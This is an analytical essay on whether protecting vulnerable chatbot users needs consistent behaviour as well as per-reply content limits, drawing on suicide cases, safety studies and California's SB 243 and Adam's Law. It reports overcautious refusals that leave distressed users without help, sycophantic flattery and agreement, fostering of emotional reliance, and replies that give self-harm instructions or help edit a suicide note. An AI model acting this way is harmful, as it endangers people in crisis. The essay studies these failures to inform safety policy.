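# Whether protecting vulnerable users of AI chatbots requires consistent behaviour as well as content limits

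## What counts as consistent behaviour, a content limit and a vulnerable user

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a large language model to reply to whatever a user types. People ask them for recipes and help with job applications. They also turn to them for company and advice about their mental health, sometimes in the middle of a crisis. Chatbot companies protect these users mostly through content limits, which are rules on what a system must or may not say in a given reply. For example, a system may have to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, or give a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. Some researchers think people at risk also need behavioural consistency, meaning that the system responds in the same kind of way to the same kind of situation, whatever the wording.

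Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had been writing to ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry, using a prompt from Reddit. At one point she told it she was having suicidal thoughts. It praised her for sharing this, urged her to see a therapist or counsellor, outlined a safety plan and gave the number of the US crisis line, 988 (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). Taken alone, this reply meets the usual content limits. But her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes Sophie would have confided in one of them if she had not had the chatbot to talk to.

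Nobody can test that belief by seeing what would have happened to Sophie without a chatbot. ChatGPT also helped edit her suicide note, according to Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, and a stricter content limit might have stopped that. But the exchange about her suicidal thoughts is hard to fault under content rules, and it still didn't bring another person in. It is unclear whether better rules for each reply would have protected her, or whether her safety also depended on how the system responded to her over months of disclosures.

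### Where content limits act

A company can set a content limit at three points, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses all of them. One is training, where reinforcement learning rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company decides what is appropriate using people's feedback and data it generates to reflect the character it wants Claude to have. Training gives the model a strong tendency to answer appropriately but doesn't guarantee that it will. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk.

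The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, also gives guidance on sensitive subjects. The last point is a classifier, a small model separate from the main one, which scans the active conversation for signs such as suicidal ideation. When it finds them, the website shows a banner with helplines, whatever Claude has written.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also uses safety routing, which passes a sensitive conversation to a different model from the one the user chose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions this routing alongside wider access to hotlines and reminders to take breaks.

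Content limits are practical because a checker can look at a reply, perhaps with the messages that led up to it, and decide whether it broke the rule. Such a check can miss sub-threshold harm, which builds up over many replies even though none of them breaks a content rule. Suppose a man tells a chatbot every night that it understands him better than his wife does, and it always answers with warmth and gratitude. After three months he has stopped confiding in her. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites earlier work on this sort of gradual escalation, in which keyword filters and checks on single replies missed risk that grew over many turns. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is an obvious way for such harm to build up, because each act of agreement can pass for politeness.

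The threshold can change, though. OpenAI now trains its models to encourage real-world connection when a user says they would rather talk to an AI than to people. Under a rule like that, the grateful answer to the husband would count as a failure. A defender of content limits can therefore respond to many examples of harm below the threshold by adding another rule, but how far that can go is part of the dispute.

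### The response policy and four kinds of consistency

"Consistent" is too loose a word to argue about without some notation. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, supply it. They sort each user message into one of five states: distress with an outside cause, internal distress, seeking help, expressing a significant belief about oneself or the world, and none of these. They sort each chatbot reply into one of seven kinds:

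- setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere
- expressing care
- giving practical advice
- asking a follow-up question
- validating a feeling
- agreeing with a belief
- anything else

A system's response policy, π(a|s), is the probability of each of seven kinds of reply, a, given what the user has just disclosed, s. For any s, the seven probabilities add up to 1.

A hypothetical chatbot might respond to internal distress with a follow-up question 60% of the time, with advice 30% of the time, and by agreeing with the user's bleak view of themselves 10% of the time. Its policy would then include π(question | internal distress) = 0.6. Chu and colleagues estimated such policies for real chatbots, using transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika. Companion chatbots are designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support.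 Four separate things can vary in such a policy, and people tend to call all of them inconsistency.

**Across repeated runs.** Language models choose their words partly at random, so a student who pastes the same message about a bad week into two new windows may get a careful question in one and a list of breathing exercises in the other. Run-to-run variance is how much a system's replies differ in quality when the same conversation is repeated. Both replies are draws from the same policy, π(a|s), and a small probability of a bad reply adds up over repeated draws. If each of the invented chatbot's replies is an independent draw with a 10% chance of harmful agreement, a user who discloses internal distress twenty times has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of receiving such a reply at least once.

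Deployed chatbots can give harmful replies in some conversations and not in others. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations with deployed chatbots, ten for each combination of chatbot set-up, simulated user and stage of suicidal crisis. Claude Sonnet 5, the least harmful system they tested, produced at least one reply that the judging model flagged as harmful in 46.7% of its conversations. Some of the variation between conversations must come from differences between the simulated users, so this figure doesn't measure run-to-run variance alone.

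Drift is a gradual change in how a system responds over a conversation or over weeks of use. For example, a woman who tells a chatbot every Sunday that she dreads work might be asked "what happened this week?" in the first month but advised to see a professional by the third. Chu and colleagues found a similar change in GPT-4.1, which asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over four weeks.

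A chatbot can respond differently to users who write nearly the same message. Suppose two brothers lose their jobs and each tells a chatbot. It gives sympathy to the one with a history of depression and asks the other what he plans to do. In comparisons that Chu and colleagues treat as exploratory, GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of users with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness when they described distress with an outside cause. Not every such difference is a fault. Most people would want a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old to get different answers to some questions. Whether that is inconsistent depends on what the situation s includes. If it includes the user's age, one fixed policy can treat the two differently.

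**Version continuity** is the extent to which behaviour users rely on stays the same when a model is updated or replaced. It is lacking when, for example, a man who chats to the same system every evening finds it brisk after an update where it used to be playful. The sharpest break is model retirement, the permanent withdrawal of a model from users. Updates are often meant to change behaviour. OpenAI reports that newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

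Companion apps change their products and underlying models without public version numbers, as Liao and colleagues point out, so users who notice that a chatbot has grown colder often can't tell whether the company updated the model or the chatbot's behaviour drifted during the conversation. Safety routing makes this even harder to tell, because it can switch models within a single conversation.

### Same words, same kind of reply, or same aim

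A second ambiguity does more damage to the debate. Two people can agree that a chatbot should be consistent over time and still disagree about what should stay the same.

Consistent behaviour could mean using the same wording each time. A chatbot that answers every mention of self-harm with an identical crisis paragraph is consistent in this sense, and a content limit that requires a crisis line encourages this approach. Such a system is easy to check, but it gives the same answer to a passing dark thought as to an emergency.

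Consistency could mean giving the same kind of reply, so that the words vary while π(a|s) stays the same. This is behavioural consistency as defined above, and it is the version researchers can measure. But a reply of the right kind can still be bad, or come with a bad one. In tests by Liao and colleagues, Grok 4.3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, recognised the simulated user's crisis in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more instances of behaviour flagged as harmful. The companion apps also scored badly, despite offering much non-judgemental listening. The exact rates should be treated with caution because the users were simulated and one model did all the judging. Still, consistent warmth and recognition of crises are clearly not enough to make a system safe.

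Consistency could also mean keeping the same aim. A good counsellor might ask an open question on Monday, mostly listen on Wednesday, and on Friday insist that the client phone someone before the session ends. The replies differ, but their purpose is still to keep the client safe and in touch with others. An observer working with only five user states could easily mistake this good judgement for drift, because the client's messages on Monday and Friday might both be classed as internal distress. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their states are coarse. Their annotators agreed less when the categories were finer, and a model that also took account of the chatbot's previous reply predicted conversations better than any that used the current state alone. The researchers also say that their estimates support claims about how systems respond, not why. Anyone judging whether a chatbot's aim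 is consistent would have to infer that aim from transcripts, which are weak evidence for it.

Someone who says that vulnerable users need consistency may mean the counsellor's steady aim. A critic who answers that a chatbot can be consistently harmful usually means consistency in the kind of reply, such as a system that reliably agrees with whatever a deluded user believes. Both can be right, because they may be using "consistency" in different senses.

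### Who is vulnerable, and how many there are

A vulnerable user is a person more likely than most to be harmed by a chatbot's reply, because of age, mental illness, acute distress or dependence on the chatbot. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) provides some evidence that the category reflects a real difference. In its tests, chatbots gave significantly more concerning replies to simulated users with a mental-health vulnerability than to simulated healthy adults with the same six types of intent.

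Who counts as a vulnerable user changes over time. Liao and colleagues based their simulated users partly on a Singapore study of suicides, and the risk factors they took from it include unemployment, relationship breakdown, failing physical health and isolation, as well as psychiatric diagnoses. Many people experience one of these in any given year. Chu and colleagues separate a user's standing psychological risk, which they measure with questionnaires, from the vulnerability expressed in a particular message. A desperate message can come from someone at low risk, and someone at high risk can spend the afternoon asking about recipes and names for a puppy, as Rottenberg did.

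That makes vulnerability hard for a system to detect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request which looks ordinary can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, and that those signs may be in a separate conversation. OpenAI therefore keeps what it calls safety summaries, short factual notes on earlier warning signs, for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Age can be just as hard to detect. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that ChatGPT's teen mode turns on from age information or when the company estimates that a user is under 18. Such an estimate can be wrong. Anthropic asks users to affirm that they are adults and flags those who later mention being younger.

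Telling the chatbot more about the user helps only a little. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that evaluators who knew a user's circumstances gave lower safety scores than evaluators who did not, especially when the user was highly vulnerable. Adding a realistic amount of that context to the user's message didn't close the gap. In π(a|s), s includes only what the user has disclosed, so even a perfectly consistent system can give the same reply to two users who have told it the same things but face very different levels of danger.

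OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the shares cannot be added together. In August 2026, NPR applied the 2025 rate of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent to a newer count of 900 million weekly users, which gives about 1.35 million people a week. Digital Trends put the user count at more than 900 million in October 2026 but gave no new estimate of the share in crisis.

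The rate is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot when events are this rare, and that it accepts some false alarms in detection to catch more real cases. The rate is just as likely to be too low, because a count of explicit indicators leaves out everyone who only hints.

Surveys cover a much wider group, most of whom may be in no danger. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which 3 in 10 American adults reported using digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Chu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of US teenagers said they had tried a companion chatbot and 52% said they used one regularly.

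## The case for putting content limits first, and the laws that take this approach

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't tell which of them are in danger, and many who are will never say so. Content limits can protect these users without identifying them. A chatbot that refuses to explain methods of self-harm to anybody will refuse the teenager who lied about her age and the man who has hidden his depression. It will also refuse a nursing student, who will have to look in a textbook. People who would put content limits first think protecting vulnerable users justifies that inconvenience.

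### Why start with single replies

Some of the gravest harms that families blame on chatbots involve specific replies. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and that he used it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). If this is true, a rule against such replies would have applied to the first one, whatever his relationship with the chatbot was by then.

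A content limit also protects people who are using a chatbot for the first time. If a woman in crisis opens a new chat and the first reply helps her to hurt herself, consistent behaviour over the following weeks cannot prevent that harm.

Content limits are fairly easy to test. A tester can write a set of dangerous questions, submit each one many times and count how often the chatbot gives an answer it shouldn't. If the runs are independent and the chatbot breaks the rule with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05, 100 clean runs rule out a failure rate above 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. Each run lasts a few seconds, so a regulator or a university department can do this. The result covers only the questions tested, and a new wording may get a different answer. But when the chatbot fails, the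 tester can show the reply to the company or a court.

Finally, content limits don't require lawmakers to decide what a chatbot should be like. One parent may want it to comfort a lonely child, while another may want it to encourage the child to find a friend. Both can agree that it shouldn't give instructions for self-harm. Lawmakers who require consistent behaviour have to decide which behaviour should stay the same, and a state legislature is poorly suited to deciding how warm a chatbot should be.

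### Basic crisis responses still fail

One reason to put these limits first is that chatbots don't reliably keep to them. Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research organisation, and colleagues studied how three chatbots handle questions about suicide, and Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) summarised their results. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 hypothetical questions into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. In 2024 the researchers put each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. They recorded whether each reply answered the question directly.

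The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never answered very-high-risk questions about suicide, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk ones. The chatbots were less consistent on high-risk questions, which ChatGPT answered directly in 78% of runs, Claude in 69% and Gemini in 20%. Gemini's lower figure probably owes little to better judgement, because one of the researchers said in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) that it generally didn't answer any of the questions, even low-risk ones.

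The same researcher mentioned a high-risk question that ChatGPT answered in all 100 runs. Answering consistently did not make ChatGPT safe on that question. It needed a better limit before more consistency could help anyone. A direct answer isn't always harmful, though. Some high-risk questions might come from a parent trying to make a house safe, and the researchers counted direct answers rather than injuries.

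*Beyond Simulations*, a later study, put the same 30 questions to newer OpenAI models. On average, GPT-5 answered the five high-risk questions directly 33.6% of the time, GPT-5.1 78.8% and GPT-5.2 56.2%. On the six very-high-risk questions, GPT-5 gave no direct answers and GPT-5.2 almost none. GPT-5.1 averaged 13.67%, nearly all of it from one question that it answered directly 81% of the time, so its limit on that question rarely held. The study also tested Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, which never answered a high-risk question directly. But Ash gave no direct answers to 20 of the 30 questions, so its score has some of the same ambiguity as Gemini's.

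Chatbots can also be too cautious. In another study that the review covers, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran whose case it assessed, however acute the risk. That response is consistent, but it would be useless to a clinic that has to decide which patients to admit.

The RAND questions are mostly requests for information. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, in *Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 paper in JMIR Mental Health, tested a wider range of messages. They drew 2,046 user inputs from 12 public datasets of conversations and posts about mental health, and had a language model sort them into six kinds of crisis or none. They dropped two inputs on which the model couldn't settle on a label. They then sent each of the rest three times to five models, without any conversation history, and collected 30,660 replies. A model scored each reply from 1, harmful, to 5, fully appropriate,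 using criteria that psychologists and people with lived experience had helped to write. These are the shares of replies that scored 1:

| Model | All messages | Messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The first column makes the models look better than they are, because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. Messages about self-harm made up only 7% of the set but drew more than 40% of Grok's harmful replies. GPT-5 nano gave harmful replies to only 0.35% of messages expressing suicidal thoughts. But if ChatGPT failed at that rate, and each of the roughly 1.35 million people a week in NPR's estimate sent one such message, about 4,700 of them would receive a harmful reply.

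These numbers depend on GPT-4o mini's imperfect scoring. Its scores came within one point of the human raters' 84% of the time, while the two humans came that close to each other 95% of the time. It also scored its own replies, but gave them the lowest average of the five models, so favouritism doesn't seem to have been a problem. The messages were in English and came from datasets representing adults. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released newer ones.

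Grok and Llama often opened a harmful reply with a brief warning and then gave detailed instructions anyway. Many of these replies would satisfy a rule that only requires a chatbot to mention professional help, so a company needs to enforce the ban on instructions separately. The models also commonly gave US helplines, though the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. And they struggled when someone asked for dangerous information without mentioning distress. Better detection alone won't solve this because, as Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note, models could label such a message as a sign of crisis and still answer it as an ordinary question.

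GPT-4o mini had a different weakness. It often answered people in crisis by apologizing, saying it couldn't provide the help they needed, and suggesting they see a professional. The judge typically gave this a 3. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages scored in the middle of the scale, a result of a limit that a stock paragraph can satisfy.

The gap between models is encouraging for anyone who wants to work on content limits first. Grok's rate of harmful replies to messages about self-harm was at least 14 times GPT-5 nano's. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute such differences more to alignment and safety engineering than to a model's size or openness. If they are right, the companies with the worst rates could reduce them substantially using methods their competitors already have.

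### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, makes content limits a legal duty for companion chatbots, which it defines more broadly than most people would. The definition covers any system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, except customer-service bots and a few other kinds. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT could well fall within it.

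An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. Referrals are easy to count, but a high number could mean either that many users are in distress or that the operator's classifier is oversensitive. The count also doesn't show whether anyone called the helpline. ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg the number of a crisis line months before SB 243 became law, so on that point it was already doing what the law now requires.

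In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed *AB 1064*, a broader bill on children's use of chatbots. In his veto message, he called the interactions that the bill addressed "abhorrent", but he wanted a way to protect children that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". He promised to build on SB 243.

The result was SB 1119, which he signed on 10 September 2026. It creates Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the bill. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), goes well beyond content limits. The table sorts the main duties in both laws by what they regulate. An asterisk marks the SB 243 duties that applied only to users the operator knew were minors. SB 1119 deletes those duties.

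| Kind of duty | SB 243 | Adam's Law, for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with crisis referrals. Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.* | Keep a crisis protocol. Take reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm, drug use, disordered eating or violence, and against sexual material, simulated romance and claims to be conscious. |
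| Disclosure | Tell users that the chatbot is AI if they could reasonably think it human, and tell all known minors.* Publish the crisis protocol. Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. | Repeat the AI notice during long interactions. Publish a child safety policy. In an imminent crisis, notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a helpline. |
| Conduct over time | Remind users to take a break at least every three hours.* | Turn off memory and push notifications by default. Limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day by default. Take reasonable measures against encouraging emotional reliance, discouraging breaks and excessive flattery. |
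| Notice to users before a service changes or closes | None | None |

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties begin on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The law sets no later date for deleting the old duties, so there seems to be a six-month gap in which the three-hour reminders have ended and the stricter limits on children's use have not begun.

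The list of conduct over time is closer to content limits than it looks, because it addresses a harm that builds up slowly with a rule against one kind of reply that contributes to it. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship between them. Suppose the husband in the earlier example were a boy of 15 who says the chatbot understands him better than his parents do. If the chatbot agreed that its bond with him gave it this understanding, its reply that first night would be the kind of claim the law targets. Nobody would have to show that he drifted away from his family over three months.

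A timer can enforce the time limits, which reduce a child's exposure to whatever the chatbot does, good or bad. They don't make the chatbot behave more consistently while the child is using it.

Turning memory off by default removes one form of continuity, because a child's chatbot can't build on what the child told it in earlier conversations. An operator may leave memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from weakening, such as limits on long conversations. The law exempts information needed to keep a child safe, which would presumably allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries. California's lawmakers evidently saw memory more as a risk to children than as a source of stability.

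Adults get much less protection than children. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages has to apply the child protections to everyone. Otherwise, a vulnerable adult has only the crisis protocol and the disclosures in SB 243. The rules against encouraging emotional reliance would not have covered Rottenberg, who was 29, unless the operator had applied them to all its users.

Even among children, Adam's Law may not fully cover the most vulnerable. It requires operators to assess the risk of certain harms, including severe psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child". That wording could leave out a reply that wouldn't upset most 13-year-olds but badly hurts one with depression. A court might read the wording more broadly, and the categories of physical and financial harm don't have this qualification.

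Neither law requires an operator to warn users before it changes a chatbot's behaviour or shuts it down. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment before an operator releases a substantial modification, meaning an update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. After its first independent audit, due by 2029 for existing chatbots, an operator must commission another before any substantial modification that its own assessment finds riskier for children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. An operator could still assess an update, find it safer, and release it without warning a child who has talked to the old version every evening for a year.

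### When no single reply breaks a rule

Critics object that this approach misses harm from conversations in which no single reply breaks a content limit. The RAND and JMIR studies couldn't have detected such harm, because they tested chatbots with isolated questions and messages.

Defenders of content limits can accept this and still argue that conduct over time is harder to define. Adam's Law, for example, requires an operator to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Whether it is excessive for a chatbot to tell a 14-year-old that her poem is brilliant depends on the poem, on whether she asked for honest criticism, and perhaps on whether the chatbot has called her last 30 poems brilliant too. Encouraging reliance for emotional support is no easier to define. "I'm here whenever you want to talk" could be a dangerous invitation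 or ordinary politeness. Two careful people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether it crosses the line, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether it contains instructions for self-harm.

Consistent behaviour is also harder to prove. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, as it does for content limits, but if the harm takes a month to appear, each trial is a month of conversation rather than a few seconds. Testers can speed this up with simulated users, but then they have to show that a simulated teenager responds to flattery as a real one would.

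Lawsuits face a similar problem. Under Adam's Law, a family that sues must show that a violation caused actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The link is fairly clear if a child follows a chatbot's instructions and is injured the same night, but if a boy becomes withdrawn over six months of flattery, the company's lawyers can attribute the change to other events in those months, such as a new school or his parents' divorce. They can also argue that the company took reasonable measures, which is all the law requires on flattery and reliance.

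I think this reply justifies an order of work better than it justifies stopping at content limits.

Courts already deal with harassment, which can consist of acts that each seem trivial on their own. Vague standards can also win support when the users are children. The state Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026).

Content limits also need to work consistently. The rate of direct answers to high-risk questions more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a company that tested only the first model would have been wrong to assume the second behaved the same way. Even if the only goal is to prevent dangerous replies, it therefore matters whether a limit holds on every run and after each update.

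## The case that vulnerable users also need stable behaviour

Some researchers want chatbots to do more than keep their content limits on every run and after each update. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared three OpenAI models in emotionally difficult conversations and concluded that variance is "a first-class safety metric". Chu and colleagues object that, of the three chatbots they studied, "none keeps engagement steady where users are most vulnerable". The case for stability rests on three premises, and any of them could be true without the others:

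- Harm can build up through replies that each pass every content rule.
- An average safety score can hide rare failures, and a failure may fall on someone in the middle of a crisis.
- People in distress rely on a chatbot to behave as they expect, so a change that nobody explains can itself hurt them.

### Harm from acceptable replies

*Towards Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 study of the risks that chatbot users report, describes a user with ADHD who told chatbots about being unable to do certain things. The chatbots accepted this, which discouraged the user from challenging their own limiting assumptions. A content filter would not flag such a reply, and it is usually polite to accept what people say about their own condition. But the harm can build up, because someone who gets the same answer every time may stop trying.

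A reply that follows the rules can also do harm. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety experts studied chatbot responses to vulnerable young people and warned that a refusal can leave a young person in a bad situation with no response at all. A tester checking only for forbidden content would count that refusal as a success.

Chu and colleagues draw on older psychological research to explain how the effects of such replies could accumulate. Rumination, or repeatedly going over one's distress, can deepen it. A belief can harden when others keep endorsing it, even after evidence has undermined it. Follow-up questions and disagreement can interrupt both processes, but a chatbot can omit both without breaking a rule. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions, set more boundaries and referred more of them elsewhere. California's SB 243 requires referrals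 when users express suicidal thoughts, so an operator could mistake this pattern for progress. Yet Chu and colleagues cite a study in which replies heavy with referrals reduced people's motivation to seek help. They conclude that "safety cannot be assessed at the individual response level alone". *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* likewise calls for evaluations that go beyond "surface-level policy compliance" to cover risk that accumulates.

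The premise is probably true, but nobody in these studies measured how much harm builds up this way. The ADHD case is one person's account, and the child-safety experts judged scenarios. Chu and colleagues recorded what chatbots said but did not track whether users got worse.

The premise also supports stability less than it first seems to. The chatbots harmed the ADHD user by agreeing again and again, and steadier behaviour would have meant more agreement. The premise shows that testers need to examine conduct over time, but it supports stability only where the stable behaviour protects people, as a habit of asking questions might.

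### Two chatbots with the same average

Suppose testers score two chatbots from 0 to 10 on recognising a crisis. System A always scores 9. System B scores 10 nine times out of ten and 0 the other time, when it misses the crisis completely. Both average 9, so they would tie in a ranking by average score. But if a man tells B about suicidal thoughts on ten separate occasions, and each reply is an independent draw, the chance that B misses at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, while A would miss none.

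Keeman and Keeman make the same comparison with a lower score, arguing that a steady 8 is better for vulnerable users than an average of 8 with an occasional 0. Whether they are right depends on how harm relates to the score. If every lost point did equal harm, A and B would do the same harm overall. Let h(s) be the harm done by a reply that scores s, with h(10) = 0. Then A does less harm than B whenever h(9) < 0.1 × h(0), that is, whenever missing a crisis is more than ten times as harmful as recognising it a little clumsily. Most people would accept that this holds when a user has suicidal thoughts, but perhaps not when a user has had a bad day at work.

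The 65% figure also assumes that failures are independent, but real failures tend to cluster. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's direct answers to very-high-risk questions about suicide came from a single question. If B's failures depend on wording, it may keep missing a woman who always hints at her distress in the same indirect way, but never miss one who states it directly. Failures may also depend on the person's condition and purpose. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, the effect of a simulated user's vulnerability varied with what that user wanted from the chatbot.

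In each row below, B misses 10% of all disclosures.

| How B's failures are distributed | Users it misses at least once in ten disclosures | Users it misses on all of their first three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, across all users | 65% | 0.1% |
| On a fifth of users, half the time | 20% | 2.5% |
| On a tenth of users, every time | 10% | 10% |

Clustering means that B fails fewer people but fails them repeatedly. If failures are independent, someone who tries again will almost certainly get a proper response, but if they all fall on the same tenth of users, those people never will, however often they try. A separate classifier could catch most independent failures, but it won't help much with clustered ones if it misses the same cases as the chatbot. Failures can also cluster in time. If an update makes the chatbot worse at recognising crises, everyone in crisis that week faces the same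 higher risk.

Averaging across different qualities can also hide a failure. Keeman and Keeman combine six scores into one and give crisis detection 30% of the weight. A reply that got the minimum score of 1 for crisis detection and 10 for everything else would still score 7.3.

Rare failures are easy to miss in small tests. Keeman and Keeman ran each scenario five times per model, and a chatbot that fails one run in ten would pass all five runs 59% of the time. The study found that crisis detection varied more in GPT-4o than in GPT-5-mini, but a language model did all the scoring and no clinician checked the scores. The first author founded the company that runs the scoring tool. These weaknesses affect the measurements more than the arithmetic about A and B.

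A defender of content limits can accept the arithmetic, because missing a crisis is a fault in a single reply. A rule requiring the chatbot to recognise crises would cover it, provided that testers used enough runs and enough different wordings. On this view, the two sides disagree less than they might think. Both should want companies to report the rate of the worst replies alongside the average. Neither has reason to prefer a chatbot that scores 3 every time, even though its scores never vary.

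### What clinical research shows about stability and change

The idea that distressed people rely on predictable behaviour comes largely from therapy. Therapists call the fixed boundaries and expectations of treatment the therapeutic frame. *Beyond the black box*, an essay arguing that AI can't replace psychodynamic therapists, treats regular session times, a consistent session length, fees and other boundaries as part of the therapy, because they give a patient a structure in which to handle strong emotions.

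A Montreal clinic that offered ketamine for severe depression gave patients three infusions, then decided on any more according to how they responded. *The Montreal model* reports that patients could come to believe that getting better would mean losing treatments and contact with the team. Many early patients' symptoms returned near the end of the course. This is the clinic's account of its own patients, with no comparison group, but the worry makes sense because patients didn't know what would happen next and had a reason to fear recovery.

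A sudden change to the frame seems unpleasant but bearable when the therapist stays the same. Werbart, Byléhn and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of Rituals, Boundaries, and Relationship*, interviewed seven Swedish patients whose therapy had moved online during the pandemic. All seven missed rituals such as the journey to the therapist's office, and six felt that their therapist had lost some of their professional stance. Patients in a similar study, *It turned into something else*, had to find a safe place at home and set up their own frame. Yet Werbart's patients rated themselves only marginally dissatisfied with the move and fairly safe after it. Werbart and colleagues found that an established, safe relationship with the therapist had made the change easier. These patients kept their therapist when the setting changed. After a chatbot update, a user has the same app and perhaps the same chat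 history, but a different model may be writing the replies.

Researchers call that relationship the working alliance. Most follow the psychologist Edward Bordin's definition, which *The foundations of the working alliance in assertive community treatment teams* sets out. He defined the alliance as the bond between therapist and client, the goals they set and the tasks they agree on to reach them. *Psychotherapy Works* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies, covering more than 30,000 courses of therapy, in which clients with a stronger alliance tended to have better outcomes. The correlation was 0.278, so differences in alliance accounted for about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

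It is hard to tell whether a stronger alliance with the therapist helps patients improve or improvement strengthens the alliance. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* cites evidence that alliance and symptom relief predict each other early in treatment, so patients may trust their therapist more because they feel better. In *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial*, which compared online with face-to-face therapy for depression, alliance ratings did not significantly predict how much patients improved in either group.

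The argument about stability has a bigger problem. Most studies in the meta-analysis measured the alliance only once during therapy, so they can show that a good relationship goes with a good outcome, but not that a steady one does. Therapists can also mend a relationship after a setback, and *Premature Dropout From Psychotherapy* cites meta-analyses that link such repairs with better results.

Studies of continuity of care are more relevant here. Researchers distinguish informational continuity, where carers know a patient's history, from management continuity, where services coordinate treatment, and relational continuity, where the patient keeps seeing the same person or team. A chatbot could have informational continuity without relational continuity. For example, a company might transfer the chatbot's memories of a user to a new model that responds quite differently.

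*Relational continuity may give better clinical outcomes* (Engström, Hansson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies of about 300,000 patients with serious mental illness. It concluded that greater relational continuity may prevent early deaths and suicides, reduce emergency visits and improve quality of life. No result favoured less continuity. But the review rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome, because none of the studies was a controlled trial. Patients who are less ill may live longer for that reason, and may also find it easier to keep appointments with the same doctor.

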